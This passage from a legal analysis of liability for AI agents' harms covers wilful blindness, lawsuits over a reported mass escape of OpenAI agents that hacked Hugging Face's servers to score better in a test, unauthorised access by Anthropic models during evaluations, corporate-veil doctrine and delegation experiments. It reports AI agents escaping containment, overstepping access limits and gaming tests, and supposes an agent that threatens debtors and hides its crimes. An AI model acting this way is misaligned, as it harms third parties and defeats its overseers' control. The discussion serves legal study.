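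An instruction to "raise recoveries" satisfies neither part by itself. Every collection firm wants to raise recoveries, and a manager who says so may have no suspicion that the agent will threaten people. The result depends on what else the manager believes and does. Suppose complaints about threats have been arriving for weeks, and recoveries have doubled since the firm began using the agent. The manager concludes that the agent is threatening people, and tells the supplier to stop keeping transcripts and send only monthly totals. A court could then treat him as knowing about the threats. If he had simply never asked for the transcripts, he would probably not meet the second part of the test.

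The firm in case B will usually meet the first part if its expectation is strong enough. A firm in case C that never suspected the risk will not, however obvious it was, because the test depends on what the defendant actually believed.

Wilful blindness is also difficult to apply because it concerns facts that already exist. When the firm first uses a new agent, the agent has not threatened anybody, so a belief that it will is only a prediction. But the agent already has tendencies that a test could reveal. A manager who strongly suspects that it becomes abusive, and cancels the test that would show this, has avoided learning an existing fact about the agent.

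An AI agent can also keep a firm ignorant of crimes without any deliberate avoidance by the firm. If the agent hid its crimes, like the AI henchman that O'Keefe and colleagues describe, the firm would stay ignorant without trying to, so a prosecutor would have to look for an earlier deliberate act, such as choosing the agent because it kept quiet. Section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code is more helpful to prosecutors because it does not require deliberate avoidance. Someone aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it unless he actually believes that it does not.

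Wilful blindness can substitute only for knowledge. It could help convict the manager of an offence like the one in *Elonis*, but extortion requires intent, which a court would still have to infer from his wish for the money and his belief about how the agent was getting it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The hardest real case so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to the complaint described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), about 700 of OpenAI's agents left their test environment during a test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's servers, seeking data that would help them score better. There is no evidence that OpenAI wanted this, so it is not an example of laundering, but it shows how far liability can reach when an operator, here also the developer, did not want the harm.

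Lawyers first turned to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that it would certainly have been a crime for a human to knowingly break into another organisation's systems in this way. Georgetown's Paul Ohm told the Senate hearing on 30 September that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, the result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes the remark as a summary of the case for holding the company accountable.

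Replacing an employee with an AI system also changes the legal position, because an employee has a mind that a court can attribute to the company. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm himself told senators that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws, which legislators wrote with human offenders in mind. Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act "as the statute exists today". He also doubted that amending it would necessarily help, since such laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies.

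The text of the Act supports him. Its main offences require a person to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. One provision covers a person who recklessly causes damage, but only if the access was intentional, so proof that OpenAI was reckless about its agents would not be enough. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised. Victims who sue under the Act must prove a violation of the same provisions, so they face the same problem of proving intent.

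Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, thinks companies can no longer plead ignorance when their agents hack someone. In his view, only the first company could say it didn't know this might happen, and after several incidents, a further one is at least "knowing". The incidents did come quickly. Within weeks, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*).

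Kajunju is right that each incident makes the next easier to foresee. But knowing that agents can hack is different from knowing that they are hacking, or being practically certain that they will during the next test. His argument is also weakest for the July break-in, which came before most of the incidents he relies on. It would be stronger against a company that repeated a test with the same defences after its agents had escaped. Even then, the Act uses the word "intentionally", and a company that tried to contain its agents, however badly, can cite the attempt as evidence that it did not intend them to get out.

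A ruling like the Ninth Circuit's, that a person "accesses" a computer when his AI agent does the work, attributes the act to a human, but the prosecution still has to prove what the human intended. Ohm saw more promise in civil law, including negligence, product liability and the rules against unfair or deceptive business practices. He told Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, that without a clearer statute there would be "a lot of confusing case law". Some of that case law may soon come from California's courts.

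### The suits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 under California's hacking statute. That statute differs from the federal one in two ways that help the plaintiff. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission or "cause[d]" the access. Knowledge may be easier to prove than intention, and a defendant can cause access without gaining it itself. LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking or using data and of introducing a "computer contaminant".

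LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It cites AB 316, which bars defendants in California from arguing that an AI acted autonomously, but barring that defence doesn't prove what OpenAI knew. LASST's more important allegation, described in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, is that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. If OpenAI knew before the attack that agents were breaking out and did nothing, a court might infer that it knowingly caused what followed. If it only knew that its precautions were imperfect, LASST has a stronger case for negligence than for hacking.

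Hugging Face is not a party to the suit, and California's hacking statute allows only the owner or lessee of the computer to seek compensation. LASST therefore sues under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff that has lost money or property ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice. LASST argues that it qualifies because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna. LASST seeks an order forbidding OpenAI, and the agents it builds, to access computer systems without authorisation, and asks for no damages.

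OpenAI's spokesperson called the break-in a serious incident but the suit "completely without merit". The company could also challenge LASST's use of AB 316, which concerns AI that has allegedly harmed the plaintiff. LASST spent money because of the attack, but the agents attacked somebody else.

California's own suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026, depends less on what OpenAI knew about the agents' conduct. It accuses the company of violating the Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, meaning a condition that interferes with the public's rights or safety. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that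 OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards during experiments, lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions and obstructing the state's investigation.

These claims do not require the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to attack. The Unfair Competition Law does not generally require intent. In a 2017 public nuisance case about lead paint, a California appeals court held that the manufacturers were liable only if they had known of the hazard when they promoted the paint. By the same reasoning, California would have to prove that OpenAI knew its testing was hazardous, but not that it knew which company the agents would attack, or that they were attacking anyone.

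California's complaint says that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of the agents' escape in the weeks before the attack. The state can leave both possibilities open because either would support its argument about foreseeability. A criminal prosecutor would have to choose between them. If employees saw the signs and carried on, they may have been reckless or, if they also avoided looking further, wilfully blind. If they missed the signs, they were at most negligent.

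California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, and Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that it also wants the company to give up any profits from them. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) adds that the state seeks the return of money that people and organisations lost, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, the penalty would be only $1.75 million per defendant, but it could be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, the order would probably matter more than the penalties for the attack itself.

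In a statement that Smalley quotes, OpenAI complained that California was singling it out for a problem that all the major AI laboratories have found. It pointed to the technical report it had published, the independent report it had commissioned, and the safeguards it had strengthened. These measures may persuade a court that the company has already done much of what an order would require. But the statement could hurt its defence to the claim about the attack, because it is hard to call a danger unforeseeable when every major laboratory has identified it.

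Bonta was still publicising the suit on 22 November (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026, so the foreseeability allegation and OpenAI's denials remain untested.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Two US senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, want to rewrite the federal hacking statute for AI agents. Their bill would hold both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. 葉 (2026), in the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, calls it the AI Agent Accountability Act and says that the US and state attorneys general could enforce it.

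Accounts of the bill differ on the required state of mind. When Hawley announced it, Roll Call described a rule against reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users. In 葉's account, a developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. "Should have known" is the language of negligence. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss, which seems to require knowledge on the operator's part and recklessness on the agent's.

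The difference would matter in a case like the one at Hugging Face. A recklessness standard would require prosecutors to prove that people at OpenAI were aware of a substantial risk and took it anyway. Under the standard 葉 describes for developers, prosecutors could succeed by proving that the safeguards were unreasonable, since OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack and could hardly deny knowing about that ability. This would close the gap in the present Act, but it could also expose people to criminal punishment for a mistake they did not notice, and Murphy has said that executives might go to prison.

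The bill would make no difference to the debt-collection firm, because threatening people is not hacking. It also faces political resistance. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee put more emphasis on competing with China, and that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. That preference makes little sense if existing law does not cover rogue agents, and experts told the same outlet that it may not. In the House, Lori Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its present term ends in January 2027.

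### Liability without intent

Lawmakers can avoid the problem of intention by not requiring proof of it. Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay for certain harms even if it took every reasonable precaution. Ohm recommended this to the Senate for cases where AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The Institute for Law & AI would apply it to developers and some deployers for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It argues that people who attack a power station with an AI system may be impossible to sue or too poor to pay, whereas the developer can compensate the victims and make the next attack harder.

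Some plaintiffs already plead strict liability. *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that the state's suit against the company and its chief executive includes strict liability alongside negligence and deception. But American courts developed strict product liability for physical goods, and they disagree about whether software counts as a product.

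The European Union has settled that point by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, defines software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. The manufacturer therefore cannot avoid liability simply by saying that the system learned the harmful behaviour on its own.

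The Directive also helps victims with evidence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has, and can presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the victim shows that they are likely. Even if a third party's act also contributed to the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same, so a long chain of companies is less useful for spreading responsibility.

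A threatened debtor in Europe might still get nothing. The Directive covers death, personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health, damage to property and the loss of data that is not used for professional purposes, so fear alone would not be enough. Her claim would usually be against the agent's manufacturer, because a firm that merely uses a product is not normally liable under the Directive unless it has substantially modified it. The manufacturer might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given scientific knowledge at the time, a defence that member states may exclude. To claim against the firm itself, she would have to rely on national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

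Hugging Face could not claim under the Directive either, because only natural persons can. The Directive also does not cover data that a business uses professionally. And OpenAI was running its agents on experimental models that it had not put on the market.

Legislators could write broader rules than these, but strict liability cannot establish that anyone deserves criminal blame. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man had collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them as scrap, believing that the government had abandoned them. The lower courts thought he was guilty of stealing government property whatever he believed. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because theft requires an intent to take what belongs to someone else. Legislatures create some offences without a mental element, like the pollution offence in *Empress Car*. A conviction for one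 of those offences establishes that harm occurred and that the defendant is legally responsible for it, but not what the defendant intended.

If every firm had to compensate the debtors its agent threatened, the firms in case B and case D would owe the same amount for the same message. But the firm in case B could estimate the compensation in advance, compare it with the extra money that threats bring in, and treat it as a cost of doing business. Only a finding about state of mind can distinguish that firm from a careful one whose agent acted in a way nobody expected.

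## What companies and chains of command show about acting through intermediaries

A firm that expects to pay compensation for its agent's threats can save money by shifting the liability to someone else. Long before AI, businesses did this by putting their riskier work into subsidiaries, and courts have often allowed it. Courts have been less lenient with leaders who committed crimes through their subordinates.

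### Why a company can shield its owner

In the 1890s a London bootmaker, Aron Salomon, sold his business to a company he had just set up. He held 20,001 of its 20,007 shares, and his wife and five of his children held one each. The company also owed him money on a secured loan. When it failed, nothing was left for its unsecured creditors, and the liquidator argued that Salomon should pay them because the company was only Salomon under another name. In *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897), the House of Lords held that the company was a separate person in law, with its own debts, even though one man controlled it.

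In the UK Supreme Court's *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013), Lord Sumption accepts that a company's separate legal personality is in a sense a fiction, but calls it "the whole foundation of English company and insolvency law". This separation can also work against the owner. In a 1925 case he cites, a man who owned and controlled a company could not claim on his insurance for its property, because the property wasn't his.

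People who trade with a company, as Salomon's suppliers did, can protect themselves by demanding security or charging more. People injured by a company usually can't, so the hardest test of the rule came from claims by people with asbestos disease.

Cape Industries, an English company, headed a group that mined asbestos in South Africa and sold it in the United States with the help of an Illinois subsidiary, N.A.A.C. Workers at a Texas factory sued, and Cape contributed to a settlement. In 1978 it closed N.A.A.C. and helped set up a new Illinois company, C.P.C., to do similar work. C.P.C. belonged to a Mr Morgan, who had run N.A.A.C., but it depended on Cape's subsidiaries for almost all its business. More workers then won a judgment in Texas against Cape, which had not defended the case. An English court would enforce that judgment only if Cape had been present in the United States.

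In *Adams and Others v Cape Industries Plc. and Another* (1990), the Court of Appeal judges had little doubt that Cape wanted to go on selling asbestos in America while making its involvement less visible and reducing, by any lawful means, the risk that American judgments would reach it. Some of its letters had a "somewhat conspiratorial flavour". The workers' lawyer argued that a court should look past a company structure if a defendant used it to evade legal limits on its conduct, rights that people already had against it, or rights they might acquire in future. The judges were willing to assume that he was right about legal limits and existing rights, but neither was at stake. They rejected his argument about future rights, holding that a group may arrange its business so that liability for future activities falls on one member and not another, and that this right is "inherent in our corporate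 law".

This is the best evidence that an intermediary can remove liability and not just hide it. The arrangement worked even though the court knew Cape's purpose, partly because the American companies were real businesses. N.A.A.C. rented its own offices, employed four people, paid American taxes and traded some asbestos on its own account. Another company in the chain, A.M.C., was little more than a name. The judges called it a facade, but this did not help the workers because A.M.C. did no business in America.

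The judges expressly left open whether Cape's conduct deserved approval, so the ruling did not clear the company morally. If the debt-collection firm put its AI agent into a properly run subsidiary, an English court might likewise make future debtors sue the subsidiary instead of the firm. The managers who planned this would still have to answer for it, and if they expected the agent to threaten debtors, using a subsidiary would not make them any less to blame.

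### Concealment and evasion

Courts are less tolerant when someone uses a company to escape a duty he already has. E. B. Horne had promised his former employer, Gilford Motor Co, that he would not compete with it for five years. He started a rival business anyway, then moved it into a company named after his wife, who held the shares with an associate. In *Gilford Motor Co v Horne* (1933), the Court of Appeal ordered both Horne and the company to stop. In *Jones v Lipman* (1962), a man agreed to sell a property, changed his mind and transferred it to a company he had bought for the purpose. The judge ordered him and the company to complete the sale.

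Lord Sumption used these cases in *Prest* to distinguish two principles that other judges had run together under words like "sham" and "facade".

- Under the concealment principle, a court may look behind a company to find out who is really acting. It does not have to disregard the company's separate personality, because it is only establishing the facts.
- Under the evasion principle, a court may disregard that separate personality if someone already under a legal duty deliberately puts a company he controls in the way, so as to defeat the duty or frustrate its enforcement.

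The case against Horne himself needed only the concealment principle. His promise covered working for others as well as for himself, so it was enough to show that he was running the business. The company had promised nothing, so the court could stop it only by applying the evasion principle.

*Prest* itself shows how narrow the evasion principle is. Yasmin Prest was divorcing an oil trader whom the trial judge thought was worth £37.5 million. She wanted seven properties that belonged to companies he controlled, which the judge called his "money box". Mr Prest had defied court orders and lied about what he owned, but the companies had acquired the properties long before the marriage broke down, so he had not put them there to evade any duty to his wife. She won because the UK Supreme Court instead inferred that the companies held the properties on trust for him. The court was readier to infer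 this because he had withheld the evidence.

Some of the justices were unsure whether Lord Sumption's two principles would cover every case, and Lord Clarke noted that nobody had argued the distinction before the court. The distinction is still useful for AI because it separates hiding responsibility from removing it. An operator that uses an AI system to hide its part in a harm gains no legal advantage once someone discovers the facts. Lord Sumption discusses a director who had a secret profit paid to an offshore company, and says the result would have been the same if the money had gone to the director's uncle. The result should also be the same if the money went to an account run by an AI agent.

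Suppose a court has ordered the debt-collection firm to stop contacting a debtor, and the firm sets up a company whose AI agent contacts her instead. This is close to Horne's case, so the evasion principle should apply. If the firm sets up the company before anyone has complained, so that future debtors will have claims only against the company, its position is closer to Cape's. Lord Sumption saw no abuse in relying on the fact that a liability belongs to the company and not its controller, since "that is what incorporation is all about".

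### What the parent company did itself

Injured people have had more success when they ignored the subsidiary's separate personality and asked what the parent had done. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the American government wanted a parent company to help pay for cleaning up a polluted chemical plant in Michigan that its subsidiary had owned. The Supreme Court held that the parent was not liable merely because it controlled the subsidiary, but would be liable if it had run the plant itself, particularly the operations related to pollution. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to examine more closely the role of one of the parent's managers, who had dealt with the plant's environmental problems but held no position at the subsidiary.

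Mr Chandler learned that he had asbestosis decades after working briefly for one of Cape's English subsidiaries, and by the time his case reached the courts the subsidiary no longer existed. In *Chandler v Cape Plc* (2012), the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that Cape itself had owed him a duty concerning his safety at work. Solicitors Journal's *When a parent company may be liable in negligence* argues that the ruling leaves the companies' separate legal personality intact, because it concerns only what the parent did or ought to have done.

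In *Vedanta Resources v Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued a local mining company and its British parent, Vedanta, alleging that the company's copper mine had poisoned their water. The UK Supreme Court allowed the claim to go ahead in England. It held that whether a parent owes such people a duty depends on how far it actually took over, supervised or advised on the relevant work. A parent might even owe a duty because it had published claims to supervise its subsidiaries, even if it didn't supervise them. Vedanta later settled without admitting liability, so no court decided whether it had owed the villagers a duty.

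These rulings may reward a parent company for paying no attention. Solicitors Journal advises the opposite, saying a parent is safest if it does everything it can to protect the workers itself. That is better for the workers, but a cynical parent might prefer to know nothing and do nothing.

It is harder for the operator of an AI system to stay uninvolved. A subsidiary's managers can run a mine without instructions from London, but somebody has to give an AI agent its goal, access and limits. If the debt-collection firm's head office does this for an agent that nominally belongs to a subsidiary, head office has run the relevant operation itself. A court that applied the reasoning in *Bestfoods* or *Vedanta* would not need to disregard the subsidiary to hold head office responsible.

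### Leaders whose subordinates are guilty too

Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a person who commits a crime through an intermediary who is not guilty is the principal offender. The doctrine does not apply when a soldier knowingly shoots civilians on orders. On the traditional view, the soldier is the murderer and the general who gave the order only instigated the crime.

The German criminal lawyer Claus Roxin disagreed with this view of the general. In 1963, soon after Israel had tried Adolf Eichmann for his part in organising the Holocaust, he proposed that a leader can commit a crime through control over an organisation. The leader must have the power to give orders within a hierarchy, the organisation must operate outside the law in the relevant respect, and the people who carry out the orders must be replaceable. If one refuses, another will step in, so the leader can count on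 the result without deceiving or threatening anybody. Both leader and subordinate are then principals.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted much of this theory in 1994, in a case against three members of East Germany's National Defence Council. Border guards had shot people trying to escape to the West. The guards were guilty of homicide, but the court held that the council members had also committed the killings, through the guards. In 2009 a Peruvian court used the same theory against former president Alberto Fujimori. An army death squad had killed 25 people in two massacres in the early 1990s. The prosecution had no written order from Fujimori, but the court inferred his responsibility from his control of the state's security apparatus and sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

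Article 25(3)(a) of the International Criminal Court's Statute, which covers crimes committed through another person, leaves room for the theory because it applies even if that other person is guilty. According to Coco, the court's judges first explored the theory in 2008, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga. They thought a leader could also secure automatic obedience by training recruits harshly enough. The trial judges later found that Katanga lacked that kind of control over his militia and convicted him only as an accessory. The court has since convicted Dominic Ongwen, a Ugandan rebel commander, of crimes he committed through his subordinates.

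AI agents may meet Roxin's condition of replaceability less well than soldiers do, even though an operator can delete one agent and start another in seconds. Replacing a soldier who refuses to shoot can work because soldiers differ, and the next one may agree. Copies of the same AI model have had the same training, so if one refuses to threaten a debtor, the others probably will too. The operator would then have to change the instructions or find another supplier. Katanga's case is a closer parallel, because an operator can count on an agent that someone has trained to obey.

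The condition that the organisation operates outside the law is a bigger obstacle. A debt-collection firm that mostly sends lawful reminders does not meet it. The German court suggested in 1994 that the theory might apply to businesses, but Roxin objected that employees of an ordinary company can be expected to refuse a criminal order, so the person who gives it cannot rely on obedience. His objection is weaker when AI agents do the work, because an agent without safeguards has no conscience or fear of a criminal record to make it refuse.

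The theory also adds little here, because Roxin devised it for subordinates who are guilty, and an AI agent is not. If a court treats the agent as an instrument, the person who orders a crime is already a principal without the theory. It also requires a leader who wants the crime or knows it will follow, so it covers case A and perhaps case B, but not C or D. The theory is useful for countering the idea that every additional link in a chain makes the person at the top less guilty. The East German leaders built an organisation in which no single guard mattered, and the court treated that as evidence of their control.

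### Sharing one system

An operator may also share an intermediary with its competitors or customers. Two American disputes concern software through which many companies allegedly produced a result that the law forbids.

Antitrust law forbids competing landlords to agree on what rents to charge. RealPage sells software that recommends rents. In August 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued the company, alleging that landlords gave it confidential information about their leases and that its software used it to recommend rents to their competitors. On this theory, the landlords could raise rents together through RealPage without speaking to one another. The company denied wrongdoing and said landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

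In November 2025 the department and RealPage proposed a settlement, which needs a federal court's approval. RealPage would pay no fine and admit no liability. Its software could no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and the company could train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old. A month earlier, 26 defendants in a separate suit by tenants had agreed to pay more than $141 million, also without admitting liability. Neither settlement determines whether the arrangement was illegal.

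In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled against guests who complained that Las Vegas hotels had all used the same company's pricing software. The court held that competitors may each choose to license the same software, and the guests had not claimed that it pooled the hotels' confidential information. The ruling suggests that liability depends on what people agreed to do with the system. The legal scholar Diamantis (2021) observed in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that there had not yet been an antitrust case of purely algorithmic collusion. The case against RealPage was not one either, because it depended on landlords choosing to share their data.

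*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that employers use to screen job applications. According to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026), Derek Mobley says that Workday's system rejected him for more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. If he is right about what happened, an employer can say that Workday made the decision because the employer never looked at his application, and Workday can say that the employer made it because Workday only supplied a tool.

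In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' legal agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf. Employers had allegedly given Workday's software the job of rejecting applicants, which their own staff used to do. She saw no reason to treat software differently from a human who did that job, since doing so could gut the discrimination laws. Under her theory, applicants can sue Workday as well as the employers. A claim can also succeed without proof that anyone intended to discriminate, if a practice puts older applicants at an unjustified disadvantage.

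In May 2025 the judge provisionally let applicants over 40 bring an age-discrimination claim against Workday together. More than 15,000 people have now joined it. In June 2026, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, she also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the age-claim group and refuse to allow further group claims, which it said could cover millions of people. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also says that two different companies built the three features in dispute, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

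Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the hearing on the age claim is due on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether the software discriminated against anybody. Workday may be right that its customers used the software in too many different ways for one trial. But if the judge splits the group, thousands of people will have to decide whether a single rejected application is worth a lawsuit, and most will surely drop the matter. Workday would then escape most of the claims without anyone finding that it was not responsible. Mills also reports that a Connecticut law has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

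### When an algorithm's act is the company's own

Both disputes would be simpler if the law said when a computer system's act counts as a company's. Diamantis starts from the rule that companies act through their employees, which does not help a victim if an algorithm caused the injury and no employee did anything wrong. Product liability covers only some of these cases. A bank that writes its own lending software has not sold a product, and American courts have not always let people sue over a product they neither bought nor used.

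His solution is to treat an injury caused by an algorithm as the corporation's own act if the corporation both controls the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. Signs of control include having designed the algorithm and being able to monitor it, modify it, override it or shut it down. Control matters because a company that has it can prevent the next injury, and benefit matters because it is unfair to take the profits of an activity and leave others with its costs.

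Requiring only control or only benefit would make too many parties responsible. A social media company controls its platform, but Diamantis does not think that everything a criminal does there is the company's act if the company makes no money from the crime. It would also be absurd to hold users responsible when a search engine harms somebody, even though they benefit greatly from it (one estimate puts the value of search engines to the average user at $17,500).

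He tests the proposal on two deaths. In the first, a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Uber had designed and monitored the car, could override it, and stood to gain from the technology, so the killing would count as Uber's act. In the second, a robot crushed Wanda Holbrook in a Michigan car-parts factory in 2015. Her employer benefited from the robot but apparently had not designed it, and may not have been able to modify or stop it. If so, her death would not be the employer's act, and her husband would have to seek redress from whichever company did have that control.

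The debt-collection firm benefits from its agent. If the firm rents the agent from a supplier, it may not be able to retrain the agent, but it can change the instructions, read the messages and switch the agent off, which is probably enough control. The supplier, which designed the agent and earns a fee, might also meet both conditions, benefit and control. The proposal has the advantage that neither company could avoid responsibility by blaming the machine, and a debtor would not have to find an employee who had made a mistake.

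It supplies only the act, but most liability also requires fault, and the firm in case D was not at fault. In earlier work, Diamantis suggested inferring a company's state of mind from patterns in the harm it does, whether people or algorithms cause it. A year of weekly threats would then be strong evidence against the firm in case B, while a single unforeseeable threat would be weak evidence against the firm in case D.

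His proposal also doesn't say which company in a group should control the agent and take the benefit. A parent company could give both to a subsidiary with very little money. The threats would then be the subsidiary's own acts, and the debtors would be in the same position as the asbestos workers.

### What an AI system lacks

Cape could rely on its subsidiaries because the law recognised them as persons with debts of their own. In this respect, an AI system protects its operator less than a subsidiary does, because without legal personhood it cannot take on a debt, and liability for what it does can fall only on a person or a company.

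The law also attaches conditions to a company's protection. A company must usually register, name its directors and keep accounts. It may not freely return its capital to shareholders when it gets into trouble, and if it fails, a liquidator can try to recover money that it paid out improperly. Unscrupulous owners can meet these conditions perfunctorily. For example, one director of Mr Prest's main company seems to have been the couple's cleaner on Nevis. But a court can try to question even a director like that. A former colleague of Mr Prest's did give evidence, which helped to establish who really owned the group.

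An AI system may also leave investigators less evidence. The judges in the asbestos case knew what Cape intended from surviving letters between its managers. An AI agent can do the work of a whole sales office without such correspondence, and there may be no record of why it acted unless the operator has chosen to keep its logs.

An operator that wanted to escape liability altogether would therefore put the AI agent into a company with little money and employ nobody there who could explain what the agent was for. The company would then owe whatever the agent's victims could claim.

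## Whether people behave worse, and are blamed less, when an AI acts for them

Most people who hand a task to an AI system have not thought carefully about liability, unlike an operator that puts its agent into a company with almost no assets. Handing over the task may still change how they behave and how others judge them. These effects can occur separately. A manager who uses an AI agent might become more willing to frighten debtors without being blamed any less, or might be treated more leniently without behaving any worse. Economists and psychologists have tested for both effects, at first with people as the intermediaries.

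### Delegating to other people

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three laboratory experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. One explanation is that the person who hires the agent feels less responsible, while the agent feels he is only carrying out orders.

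In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how delegating a decision affects blame. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. One member, the "dictator", could split 20 points equally or choose an unfair split that gave 9 points each to himself and a second member and 1 point each to the other two. He could also leave the choice to the second member. One of the two who stood to lose from the unfair split could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

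Dictators who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the delegate chose it, the dictator lost 1.31 points and the delegate lost 3.96. Dictators seem to have expected this, since 17% delegated when nobody could punish them and 56% did when somebody could.

In another version, the dictator could delegate only to a computerised die with a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. When the die chose that split, he lost 2.98 points to punishment, compared with 4.64 when he chose it himself. Using the die reduced his punishment by more than a third, even though a die cannot deserve punishment.

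Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people punish each person according to how much that person's action raised the chance of the unfair result. Suppose observers initially expect a 40% chance of an unfair split. The dictator then delegates to someone who is unfair 90% of the time, and that person chooses the unfair split. The dictator has raised the chance by 50 percentage points and the delegate by the remaining 10, so the dictator bears five-sixths of the responsibility. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on inequality or on kind and unkind intentions. By the same measure, an operator whose agent reliably does harm would bear most of the responsibility, because deploying the agent accounts for most of the increase in risk.

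People may be less lenient about harm that someone causes through another person when they think harder about it. Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) ran four experiments on such judgements in *Dirty work, clean hands*. Participants were more lenient towards indirect harm when conditions favoured intuition, but not when they favoured reflection, such as when participants compared direct and indirect harm side by side. The public usually hears about one company at a time, so it has little chance to make that comparison.

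### Telling a machine to cheat

The fullest evidence on machines comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), which used a standard test of honesty. Each participant watched ten die rolls and reported the numbers, earning one cent per point reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, while falsely reporting all sixes earned 60.

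In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to one of four methods, in which they either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated which number the machine should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
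| Training data | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| High-level goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants in the machine conditions choose whether to delegate. About half did so with each method, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern as in the first experiment.

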